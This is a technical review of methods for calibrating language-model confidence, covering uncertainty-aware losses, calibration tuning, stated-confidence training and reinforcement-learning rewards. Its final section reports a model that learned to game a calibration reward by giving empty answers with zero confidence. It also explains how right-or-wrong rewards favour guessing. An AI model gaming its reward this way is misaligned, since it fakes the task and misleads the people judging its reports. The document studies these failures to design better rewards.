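*Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models with Uncertainty-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Krishnan et al., 2024) introduced uncertainty-aware causal language modelling (UA-CLM), which replaces the ordinary next-token loss. This loss favours low entropy when the model's most likely token is correct and high entropy when it is wrong.

During training, the model reads the question and the reference answer up to position i, then computes its probabilities for the next token. Let pᵢ be the probability of its top choice and Hᵢ the token entropy. If the top choice matches the reference token, the position goes into group R (right), and otherwise into group W (wrong). The loss is

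L = −(1/|R|) Σ_R (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − tanh Hᵢ) − (1/|W|) Σ_W pᵢ ln(tanh Hᵢ),

where |R| and |W| are the numbers of positions in the two groups.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, squashes entropy into the range from 0 to 1. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, entropy can exceed 10, but tanh is already 0.76 at an entropy of 1 and 0.96 at 2, the entropy of an even split among about seven tokens. Beyond that point, more entropy barely lowers the loss on a wrong token, so training barely pushes the model to spread probability over the whole vocabulary.

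Each group also has a weight that depends on the top choice's probability, and the largest penalties fall on wrong top choices with high probability. If there are only two possible tokens, a wrong top choice contributes 1.04 at probability 0.9 and 0.26 at 0.5, while a right one contributes 0.04 at 0.9 and 0.46 at 0.5.

The loss averages each group separately, so each token in the smaller group gets more weight. In a batch with 95 right tokens and 5 wrong ones, each wrong token counts 19 times as much as each right one.

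When the predicted token is wrong, the UA-CLM loss depends on the reference token's probability only through the entropy, which treats all tokens alike. Suppose the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.9 and the reference is "Paris". Moving probability from "Lyon" to "Paris" lowers the loss, but moving it to an equally unlikely "Nice" lowers it just as much. UA-CLM can therefore discourage the wrong answer without directly teaching the right one. Krishnan and colleagues also tested mixing UA-CLM with the ordinary loss, which directly trains the model to raise the reference token's probability.

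A model's top token can also differ from the reference when its answer is right. If the reference is "Paris" and the model's top choice is "It", as in "It is Paris", the loss counts that token as an error and raises its entropy. This matters less once the model has learned the reference format. The opposite problem occurs inside long names. Given the first two tokens of "DEEPSEEK" from the reference, a model can often predict the rest with confidence, even if it would never have started the name correctly on its own.

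The idea comes from earlier work on classifiers. Krishnan and Tickoo's *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (2020) counts four kinds of prediction: accurate and certain, accurate and uncertain, inaccurate and certain, and inaccurate and uncertain. Its loss uses the same tanh scaling as UA-CLM and is zero only when every accurate prediction is certain and every inaccurate one is uncertain. The 2020 paper presents this loss as a penalty to add to an existing loss, whereas UA-CLM can be used alone, so UA-CLM's own minimum matters more.

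### Where the UA-CLM loss has its minimum

UA-CLM is not a proper scoring rule, although Krishnan and colleagues describe it as encouraging well-calibrated uncertainty. A small calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why it is not proper.

Suppose the same context comes up many times and only two tokens can follow. The model gives its top choice probability p, and that choice is right a fraction q of the time, where q is between 0 and 1. Every occurrence has the same p and the same entropy H(p), so the average over the right tokens is the same whether there are ten of them or a thousand. The same goes for the wrong tokens. The true frequency q therefore drops out, leaving

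L(p) = −p ln tanh H(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − tanh H(p)).

The table compares this with the ordinary loss for two values of q.

| Probability of the top choice | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-CLM, any q | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 1.08 |
| Ordinary loss, q = 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary loss, q = 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

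The ordinary loss is lowest when p, the probability the model gives its top choice, equals q, the rate at which that choice is right. The UA-CLM loss is lowest near p = 0.67 whatever q is, which is overconfident if the top choice is right 60% of the time and underconfident if it is right 90% of the time. Separate averaging is only part of the cause. If the loss averaged all the tokens together, the best p would depend on q, but it would still be too high at q = 0.6 (about 0.74) and q = 0.8 (about 0.84).

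Real batches mix many contexts, and on such batches the loss does reward separating right tokens from wrong ones. Suppose half the positions come from a context where the top choice is right 90% of the time, and half from one where it is right 70% of the time. Most of the wrong tokens come from the second context, so the loss falls if the model raises its entropy there and lowers it in the first. The loss is lowest when the model gives its top choice a probability of about 0.79 in the first context and 0.53 in the second. These probabilities rank the two contexts correctly, but both are lower than the true rates of 0.9 and 0.7.

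The best probabilities also depend on what else is in the batch. If the top choice in the second context were right only half the time, the best probability for the first would be 0.84 instead of 0.79, even though the first context is unchanged. The loss therefore directly trains the model to discriminate between tokens but only loosely constrains their probabilities.

UA-CLM may still improve calibration in practice. Fine-tuning starts from a model with fairly good probabilities and runs for a limited number of steps, and ordinary training tends to push those probabilities too high. A loss that lowers the model's confidence in wrong tokens can bring its average confidence closer to its accuracy. How close depends on the data, the length of training and the starting model, so the effect has to be measured. Krishnan and colleagues report better calibration than with standard fine-tuning across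 several question-answering datasets and models.

### What happens during training

*Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models with Uncertainty-Aware Fine-Tuning* tracks token entropy during training, separately for right and wrong tokens. Standard fine-tuning lowered entropy in both groups, so the model became more certain of its mistakes as well as its correct predictions. This is what overfitting to a small dataset should produce. With UA-CLM, entropy on wrong tokens rose instead.

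These curves show that the loss has its intended effect on tokens. They are weaker evidence about whole answers, because each token's entropy is measured after a reference prefix, which the model does not have when it writes on its own. After making one error, a model may continue with low entropy because the rest of the sentence follows naturally from that error.

Training with UA-CLM took only 1.06 to 1.07 times as much computation as training with the ordinary loss, because the entropy is calculated from probabilities that the model has to compute anyway. UA-CLM also needs no sampled answers or grader, since the reference text alone determines which tokens count as wrong.

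### Other changes to the loss

Krishnan and colleagues compared UA-CLM with unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop models from repeating themselves. In their tests, 43% of the word sequences in greedy continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their loss keeps the ordinary term and adds a penalty for giving probability to a set C of unwanted tokens:

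L = −ln p(reference) − α Σ_C ln(1 − p(c)).

In the basic version, C contains every earlier token of the text except the current reference. Unlike UA-CLM, this loss always raises the reference token's probability, but it is not designed for calibration. Suppose only two tokens can follow, and one of them has appeared earlier in the text and is the true continuation 30% of the time. With α = 1, the loss is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of 18% instead of the correct 30%. This bias helps reduce repetition.

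*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) tests selective smoothing, which is more similar to UA-CLM. It also sorts tokens by whether the model's top choice matches the reference. If it matches, the token keeps the ordinary loss. If not, the token gets a loss that is lowest when the model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. This isn't a proper scoring rule either. With a two-token vocabulary and equal weights on the two losses, minimizing the loss would give a probability of 0.85 to a top choice that is right 70% of the time.

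Label smoothing applies the same rule to every token. It lowers the target for the reference token from 100% to 1 − β and spreads the remaining β evenly over the vocabulary. For β = 0.1 and a large vocabulary, the probability that minimizes the loss is about nine tenths of the true one, so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.5 becomes 0.45. That helps if the model would otherwise be overconfident by a similar amount. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that smoothing lowered calibration error on MMLU after instruction tuning, with almost no effect on accuracy. The benefit was clear for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but shrank at 3 billion and 1 billion. They attribute this to the limited ability of small models with large vocabularies to concentrate their probabilities, which leaves less overconfidence for smoothing to remove.

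Another option is to add a bonus for high entropy on every token. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that this can damage factual knowledge, because the tokens on which a model should stay certain are often names and numbers. Restricting the bonus to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy gave much better results on knowledge-heavy tasks outside the training domain. UA-CLM avoids some of this damage by raising entropy only where the model's top choice is wrong.

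Wang and colleagues do almost the opposite with CogCalib, which adds label smoothing or a similar penalty only where the ordinary loss is below a threshold. They take a loss that low as a sign that the model already knows the answer, and they reset the threshold during training using a separate set of questions. On seven tasks, two of them with open-ended answers, CogCalib cut Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% relative to standard fine-tuning. The threshold separated known from unknown examples with about 99% accuracy on multiple-choice tasks but only 84% on the open-ended ones.

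CogCalib holds confidence down on material the model gets right, which is where Wang and colleagues found overconfidence growing. UA-CLM raises confidence on that material and lowers it on errors. Both can reduce average overconfidence. If a model trained with UA-CLM also stays uncertain when it gets new questions wrong, its confidence should better distinguish correct answers from errors.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning adds calibration error to the loss. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) sort training questions into bins by the model's confidence, measure the accuracy in each bin, and penalise the squared difference between the confidence and that accuracy. The penalty has to be combined with another loss, because when they trained on it alone, the model ended up guessing among four options, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration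 error.

The penalty was largely unnecessary in their main experiments. They took four models that preference training had made overconfident and fine-tuned them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. ECE fell from between 0.14 and 0.20 to between 0.02 and 0.07, and the results were similar with or without the penalty. Most of the improvement came from ordinary loss on relevant questions, as expected of a proper scoring rule when the model has not yet overfitted.

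That success may depend on the training settings. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), including several of the same researchers, applied calibration-aware fine-tuning to the same four models. They again took training and test questions from the same multiple-choice collection, but got an ECE of about 0.24 on each model.

Jin and colleagues propose another method, CALM, which has two levels. The lower level trains the model on the ordinary loss, but with an adjustable multiplier and offset on each vocabulary token's score. The upper level changes those multipliers and offsets to raise entropy on held-out inputs, while the lower level keeps the entropy from rising without limit. Since the upper level doesn't involve checking whether answers are right, the method relies on the model being overconfident at the start.

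They also tested free-form answers, training on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. Averaged over the four models, ECE was 0.085 before any calibration training and 0.067 with CALM. The alternatives all raised ECE, to 0.102 with a plain entropy penalty, 0.111 with calibration-aware fine-tuning at its best settings, and 0.646 with label smoothing, which collapsed. Most of CALM's gain came from Vicuna and Mistral, and the other two models hardly changed. The comparison did not include UA-CLM.

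Some methods keep a proper scoring rule and change what it scores. *ConfTuner* (2025), for example, has the model state its confidence and applies a version of the Brier score to the tokens that state it, so the loss is lowest when the stated confidence is as close as possible to the chance that the answer is right.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) instead changes the next-token targets for prompts where the correct distribution is known. Suppose the answer should be 12 with probability 0.3, 15 with 0.2 and 20 with 0.5, and each digit is one token. The target for the first digit is then 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "2". After a "1", it is 0.6 for "2" and 0.4 for "5". With these targets, the ordinary loss no longer pushes the model towards certainty. For factual questions, though, nobody knows in advance what probability the model should give each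 answer.

### Rescaling after training

Temperature scaling leaves the trained model unchanged and divides all its token scores by one number τ before converting them to probabilities. Researchers choose the τ that gives the lowest ordinary loss on a held-out set. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, τ = 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. The tokens keep their order at each step, so the model's top choice stays the same. Because temperature scaling takes so little compute, it is a natural baseline for any new training loss.

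Fitting the temperature can improve discrimination as well as calibration for free-form answers. A higher temperature can bring out alternative answers when the model is less sure, which changes how the samples group by meaning. Lamb and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short-answer questions, using seven ways of computing confidence from samples. They found that a fitted temperature consistently improved calibration and discrimination over fixed settings. It also beat a method that predicts a separate temperature for every token, which they say overfits to filler words.

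The main weakness is that a temperature that works for one kind of question may not work for another. Jin and colleagues compared ECE on multiple-choice questions without temperature scaling, with a temperature fitted in a different domain, and with one fitted on matching questions.

| Model | No scaling | Different domain | Matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
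| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A single temperature fitted on matching questions removed most of the calibration error for Llama and Mistral, and about half for Vicuna and OLMo, which had smaller errors to begin with. A temperature fitted on another domain made two of the four models worse calibrated than before.

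## How are models taught to state their confidence from graded examples?

We can show a model its own answers with grades and train it to predict which are right. This is more direct than changing the next-token loss or the temperature, which both affect how the model spreads its probability over words. The prediction is about an answer's meaning, so "Paris" and "It is Paris" can get the same confidence.

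### The common recipe

Most versions have four steps:

1. The model answers a few thousand training questions, once or several times each.
2. A person, a program or a judge model grades each answer against a reference.
3. The researchers turn the grades into a target confidence. The simplest target is the grade itself, 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. The model, or a small part added to it, reads each question and answer and learns to output the target.

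A model can learn a confidence of 0.7 from grades of 0 and 1 because it can't tell every right answer from every wrong one. Suppose it names the directors of 100 obscure films and gets 70 right, but all 100 answers look equally plausible to it. If it gives each answer the same probability of being right, its average loss is lowest when that probability is 0.7. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss applied to a yes-or-no question, so it is again a proper scoring rule. A large model can still overfit by memorising which 70 answers were right.

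The model also learns the grader's mistakes. If a lenient judge accepts 80 of the 100 answers, the trained confidence will be about 0.8, and a test with the same judge will show perfect calibration. Kapoor and colleagues checked several graders on Llama-2-13B's answers in five exam subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of accuracy differed from human estimates by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4 and 16.8 for a program that looked for the reference answer inside the response. They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was cheaper and faster than GPT-4.

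### From GPT-3 to calibration tuning

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence next to its answers to elementary mathematics problems. The target confidence for each problem was GPT-3's average accuracy on problems of that type. If GPT-3 solved 60% of one type, every problem of that type got a target of 60%, so the targets ignored differences in difficulty within a type. GPT-3 still became reasonably well calibrated, even on types of problem it had not trained on.

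*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), which requires no training, and P(IK), which models are trained to estimate. P(IK) is the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, estimated without reference to any proposed answer. The trained estimates partly generalized to other tasks but were less well calibrated on them.

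Kapoor and colleagues developed these ideas into calibration tuning. They used Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, and the chat versions of all three. Each model answered about 20,000 questions from 16 existing datasets, choosing the most probable token at each step. They then trained LoRA adapters to predict whether each answer was correct, with "i" standing for no and "ii" for yes. The probability of "ii" is the model's confidence in its answer. They fitted a temperature on 2,000 held-out examples after this training.

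The adapters are active only while the model judges an answer. The original model still writes the answers, so accuracy can't change.

A penalty that kept the adapted model's predictions close to the original's greatly improved calibration. Averaged over the six models, it reduced ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but barely changed AUROC, which rose from 0.702 to 0.716. The paper does not state whether these figures come from multiple-choice or open-ended questions.

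On MMLU questions without answer options, calibration tuning improved ECE and AUROC over prompting methods such as P(True) and stated confidence. Even the weakest tuned model, Llama-2-7B, was much better at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones than any untuned model with prompting alone, including the newer Llama 3 models. Training sets ranged from 200 to 20,000 graded answers. Training on 1,000 worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and adding more helped less after about 5,000.

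Another group found a more modest gain from calibration tuning. *HADEMIF* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a new method on five sets of questions with short free-form answers. For Llama-2-7B, average ECE was 0.118 with the geometric mean of the token probabilities as confidence, and 0.075 after calibration tuning. More than half of that improvement came from one set, Natural Questions, where ECE fell from 0.171 to 0.051. On WikiQA, it fell only from 0.075 to 0.070.

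### What each target teaches

Suppose we ask a model "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, and it answers "Sydney" eight times and "Canberra" twice. The table shows the confidence each kind of target would assign to a "Sydney" answer.

| Target | Value for "Sydney" | What the model learns to report |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the question type | 0.60, if it gets 60% of capitals right | How hard such questions usually are |
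| Grade of this answer | 0 | How likely this answer is to be right |
| Success rate over the ten samples | 0.20 | How likely a new answer would be to be right |
| The model's own P(True), corrected | 0.75, if 75% of answers with the same P(True) are right | How often answers it rates this highly are right |
| Agreement with the other nine samples | 0.78 | How consistently it gives this answer |

A single grade is a noisy target. If similar answers are right 70% of the time, one grade has a standard deviation of 0.46 around that rate, compared with 0.14 for the average of ten independent grades. This noise averages out over many questions, so one graded answer per question can be enough.

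The success rate is less noisy, but it is the same for every answer to a question. In the example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" would both get 0.20, so a model trained on this target could not learn to give the right answer higher confidence. The target suits P(IK), which estimates whether to trust the model with a question at all.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, worked with two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.0, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They started from each model's own P(True). For TriviaQA, they used 2,000 graded questions to correct P(True) by isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never goes down. They then turned the corrected values into words using a survey of how people interpret phrases such as "likely" and "little chance". Finally, they used standard fine-tuning to train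 each model on about 7,600 to 12,600 of its own answers with these phrases attached.

Most of that training set needs no grades, because only the correction uses them. However, the correction can't reverse the order of two answers. If the model's P(True) is higher for "Sydney" than for "Canberra", the target for "Sydney" will be at least as high as the target for "Canberra". The method can therefore repair calibration, but its targets rank answers no better than the model's P(True) did.

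The fine-tuned Gemini models were well calibrated on new questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, a set derived from Google searches. Chaudhry and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of the fine-tuning because P(True) remained poorly calibrated on it even after correction. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so this weakness affects errors that a model may make with confidence.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (Eikema et al.) needs no grades because it bases stated confidence on agreement among a model's own answers. The model answers each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. For each answer, a smaller model counts how many of the other nine do not contradict it. That share determines a hedge, such as "likely", which another model works into the answer. The original model then trains on all ten hedged answers to each question, so that it learns to hedge without changing how often it gives each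 answer.

For OLMo-2-13B, the faithfulness score cMFG rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, with similar results on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Accuracy on the three datasets fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Attaching the hedge as a separate sentence instead gave a cMFG of 0.73.

The gain in cMFG is hard to interpret because hedging every claim would also raise the score. A version of the method that states its confidence as a number scored 0.81 on PopQA, the highest of the three, although its confidence never exceeded 0.8. The version that puts hedges in its sentences used a wider range, from "impossible" for 34% of its answers to "certain" for 2%, so it doesn't hedge every answer equally.

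Low agreement also leads to misleading wording. If a model names ten different directors in ten attempts, each answer has an agreement of 0, and the matching hedge is "impossible". The model then writes that it is impossible for a certain person to have directed the film, when it has only made a poor guess. High agreement can make a wrong answer sound certain, and Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this.

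### Scoring a written number

With a yes-or-no question, the probability of "yes" serves as the confidence. A confidence that the model writes as a number needs a different loss. Suppose each right answer in the training text is followed by "100%" and each wrong one by "0%". If 70% of similar answers are right, training with the ordinary loss leads the model to give "100%" a probability of 0.7 and "0%" a probability of 0.3. If it always writes its most probable token, it will then state 100% for all of these answers.

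*ConfTuner* avoids this by scoring the numbers according to their values. The model writes an answer followed by "Confidence:", and the method reads its probabilities q₀, q₁, …, q_N for the possible confidence tokens, where token i stands for i/N. With y as the grade, the loss is

L = Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)².

If similar answers are right a fraction η of the time, token i has an expected loss of (i/N − η)² + η(1 − η). For η = 0.7, writing 70% gives an expected loss of 0.21, 90% gives 0.25 and 100% gives 0.30. The mixture of "100%" and "0%" that the ordinary loss produces gives 0.42. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to η.

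The researchers trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require combining several facts. Each question had one graded answer. Training took four minutes on four graphics cards. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four other datasets, before and after training.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
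| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

Calibration improved much more for Llama and Ministral than for Qwen. On HotpotQA itself, Qwen still had an ECE of 0.42, compared with 0.04 for Llama. The proof shows where the loss has its minimum, but short training may stop far from it. The gains in AUROC were more even, but all three models were still far from reliably separating right answers from wrong ones.

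The method can reduce accuracy because it changes the same weights that produce the answers. Llama's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. The researchers added an ordinary loss term for Llama to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Without it, the model sometimes left out the confidence or repeated itself.

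Models state their confidence more accurately after giving an answer than before. When *ConfTuner*'s Llama model had to state its confidence first, average ECE rose from 0.108 to 0.177 and AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.643. Chaudhry and colleagues also got the best calibration from hedges placed after the answer. They suggest that early hedges did worse because they influenced the answer. Answering first also lets the model take its answer into account when it states its confidence.

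These methods may teach a model to judge answers in general more than to inspect its own uncertainty. *ConfTuner* trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings were better calibrated than GPT-4o's own stated confidence, with an average ECE of 0.097 against 0.164. They also separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.628 against 0.595. Kapoor and colleagues found that a tuned Mistral-7B ranked Llama-2-7B's answers better than a tuned Llama-2-7B did. A small open model can therefore provide confidence scores for a model whose weights are not public.

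### Uncertainty heads

An uncertainty head, such as the probe that Kapoor and colleagues trained, is a small network that estimates confidence from a model's activations. Training changes only the head, so the model's answers stay the same.

*ConfTuner* compares its own method with two such heads on Llama-3.1-8B. A single-layer head on the frozen model, with randomly initialized weights, had an average ECE of 0.200 and an AUROC of 0.634. Initializing the head with the model's own output weights improved these to 0.131 and 0.656. ConfTuner's method, which trains the model itself, achieved 0.108 and 0.674. Most of the useful information was therefore already in the frozen activations, at least for these datasets, and a head may be the better choice where the model's accuracy must not change.

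Confidence is harder to estimate from the question alone. Zhou and colleagues tested P(IK) as a linear layer on the activations at the question's last token. Its average ECE on the five short-answer sets was 0.225, almost twice that of the untrained model's token probabilities.

*HADEMIF* also adds small networks, with less than 2% as many parameters as the language model, but they do change its answers. One network is a trainable decision tree. It reads features of the model's output, such as token entropy and the similarity between three responses, and produces a strength a between 0 and 1. The other reads the activations and produces a positive number m for each vocabulary token. The new token probabilities are proportional to

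p(token) / m(token)ᵃ.

Suppose "Lyon" has probability 0.9, "Paris" has probability 0.1, and a = 1. If m is 0.8 for "Lyon" and 0.2 for "Paris", the probability of "Lyon" falls to 0.69. If m is 0.95 for "Lyon" and 0.05 for "Paris", the probability of "Lyon" falls to 0.32, so the model answers "Paris" instead.

The networks learn without any grades, by lowering the ordinary next-token loss on reference answers. Zhou and colleagues interpret *a* as the probability that the model is hallucinating, but nothing in the training ties it to that meaning, because training sets *a* to whatever strength of correction makes the reference text more likely.

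On the same five sets, the added networks lowered Llama-2-7B's average ECE from 0.118 to 0.070, and fine-tuning the language model alongside them lowered it to 0.058. Accuracy among the most confident half of the answers rose from 45.1% to 52.0% with the networks alone and to 54.1% with fine-tuning. AUROC would help show whether this gain reflects better answers or better ranking, but the researchers chose not to use it because they wanted to measure how well thresholds filter out wrong answers.

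### Supervised training compared with reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues compared three ways of training the same model on the same questions. They first measured five open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, without further training. Average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 and ECE from 0.11 to 0.26. They then trained only Qwen3-4B, which its developer had already trained with reinforcement learning.

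Four of the seven tasks are classification, where confidence is the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. The other three are free-form tasks, where confidence is the model's P(True) for its own answer. These are school mathematics, TriviaQA with supporting passages, and TriviaQA without them.

Each method trained for 1,600 steps on 35,000 examples:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** used the ordinary loss. The examples included right and wrong answers by the model itself, labelled "Yes" or "No".
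- **GRPO**, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was 1 for a right answer or a right verdict on an answer, and 0 otherwise.
- **DPO** paired each supervised training response with a worse one, which for free-form questions was simply an empty string.

The last two columns below average the three free-form tasks.

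| Training | Accuracy, all tasks | ECE, all tasks | AUROC, all tasks | ECE, free-form | AUROC, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.161 | 0.822 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.049 | 0.910 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.131 | 0.851 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.114 | 0.777 |

Supervised training clearly gave the best confidence scores. Accuracy on the free-form tasks stayed at 73.1%, so fewer errors can't explain the improvement there. But the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, which favours all three methods.

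Xie and colleagues credit the result to maximum likelihood, the ordinary next-token loss. On free-form tasks, though, the confidence is the model's judgment of its own answer, and the supervised model had trained on graded examples of such judgments. The result therefore supports training on graded answers, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning on reference answers alone would have the same effect.

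Accuracy also depended on which solutions were used for training. It fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when the model was fine-tuned on the worked solutions supplied with the school mathematics dataset, but rose to 94.6% when it was fine-tuned on its own correct solutions.

Compared with the starting model, GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered average AUROC, although according to the paper's summary both methods made confidence less reliable. The researchers attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, but that doesn't fit the result on TriviaQA without passages, where DPO cut ECE from 0.255 to 0.172 while accuracy fell by about one point.

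GRPO and DPO left the confidence scores too extreme. On TriviaQA without passages, the starting model gave 60% of its answers a confidence of about 1.00. These answers made up six tenths of the ranking, and accuracy ranged from 45% in the lowest of those tenths to 94% in the highest. After GRPO, the less confident half of the answers had confidence near 0, although 24% of them were right. The supervised model's scores were much closer to its accuracy. One tenth with 44% accuracy had an average confidence of 0.46, and the top tenth, with 98% accuracy, had an average of 0.94.

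Graded scores are useful for deciding which answers need extra help. Xie and colleagues had the model look up supporting passages whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 2% to 84% for the supervised model, but only from 25% to 31% for the starting model. With a threshold of 0.7, the supervised model looked up passages for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking them up for every question.

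GRPO favours extreme confidence because of its yes-or-no reward. Suppose answers of a certain kind are right 70% of the time. A model that always says "Yes", judging them correct, earns an average reward of 0.70, while one that says "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" otherwise earns 0.58. The supervised loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning could avoid this flaw by using a reward based on a proper scoring rule, which would be highest on average when the model states the true probability.

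## Which rewards make a model report confidence honestly?

Whether reinforcement learning makes a model honest about its confidence depends on the reward. The usual reward for training on reasoning is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which favours guessing. If a model has a 10% chance of naming the right year, a guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so a right answer earns 1 whether the model calls it certain or doubtful.

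Kalai and colleagues make the same argument about benchmarks. If two models differ only in that one answers "I don't know" when unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on any test that gives no credit for "I don't know". Most of the main benchmarks give none, so developers who select models for high scores also select for guessing.

### Charging for wrong answers

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. For a threshold t between 0 and 1, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

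p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, because it will earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. At 60% it would lose 0.6 on average, so it should abstain.

This rule is hard to train with. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used it as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with a random t in each prompt. The model abstained about equally often whatever t was, and it abstained even at t = 0, where wrong answers are not penalized.

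In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with a fixed threshold. They gave 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error, which is the rule above with t = c, rescaled. In a maze game, a small network could head for a distant goal or for an easily reached safe square. The network soon went to the safe square every time when it was worth 0.4, but almost never when it was worth 0.1. They argue that a model that nearly always abstains rarely samples a real attempt, so it gets almost no signal to start trying again.

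They fixed this by training on logarithms of probabilities instead of the average reward:

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log P(no error).

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, which keeps the model from always abstaining. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These figures imply that the model abstained on at least 73% of the problems.

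### From thresholds to a stated number

The choice to answer or abstain shows only whether the model's confidence is above one threshold. In Wu and colleagues' second approach, the model always answers and also states a confidence c. Its reward is the average of what it would have received at each threshold t from 0 to 1 if it had answered when c was at least t and abstained otherwise. For this calculation, they rescaled the points to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which doesn't change the best choice at any threshold. The resulting reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

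Both cases fit one formula. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (c − y)².

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already reached this formula more directly, by subtracting the squared confidence error from the ordinary reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its average reward is

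p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (c − p)².

The second term is 0 when the stated confidence equals p and negative otherwise. At a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, stating 0.8 earns 0.32, and stating 1.0 earns 0.20. A model that honestly states p earns p² on average, which grows with p, so it earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

### Rewards that a model can game

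Two earlier methods left out the correctness term. SaySelf (2024) rewarded a small squared error, and Rewarding Doubt (2025) used a version of the logarithmic score, clipped to keep it finite. Both scores are proper scoring rules, so for any given answer, the model scores best on average by reporting its true confidence. But the model also chooses the answer, and it can score higher by choosing a wrong one. With the squared error alone, a model that tries its best and honestly reports a 60% chance of being right scores −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0, the highest possible score.

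Damani and colleagues saw a model learn this trick when they took one already trained for correctness and continued training it on the squared error alone. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was perfect. They then applied the reward only to the text after the answer, an idea from Rewarding Doubt. This kept accuracy at 62%, though calibration and discrimination were weaker than with RLCR.

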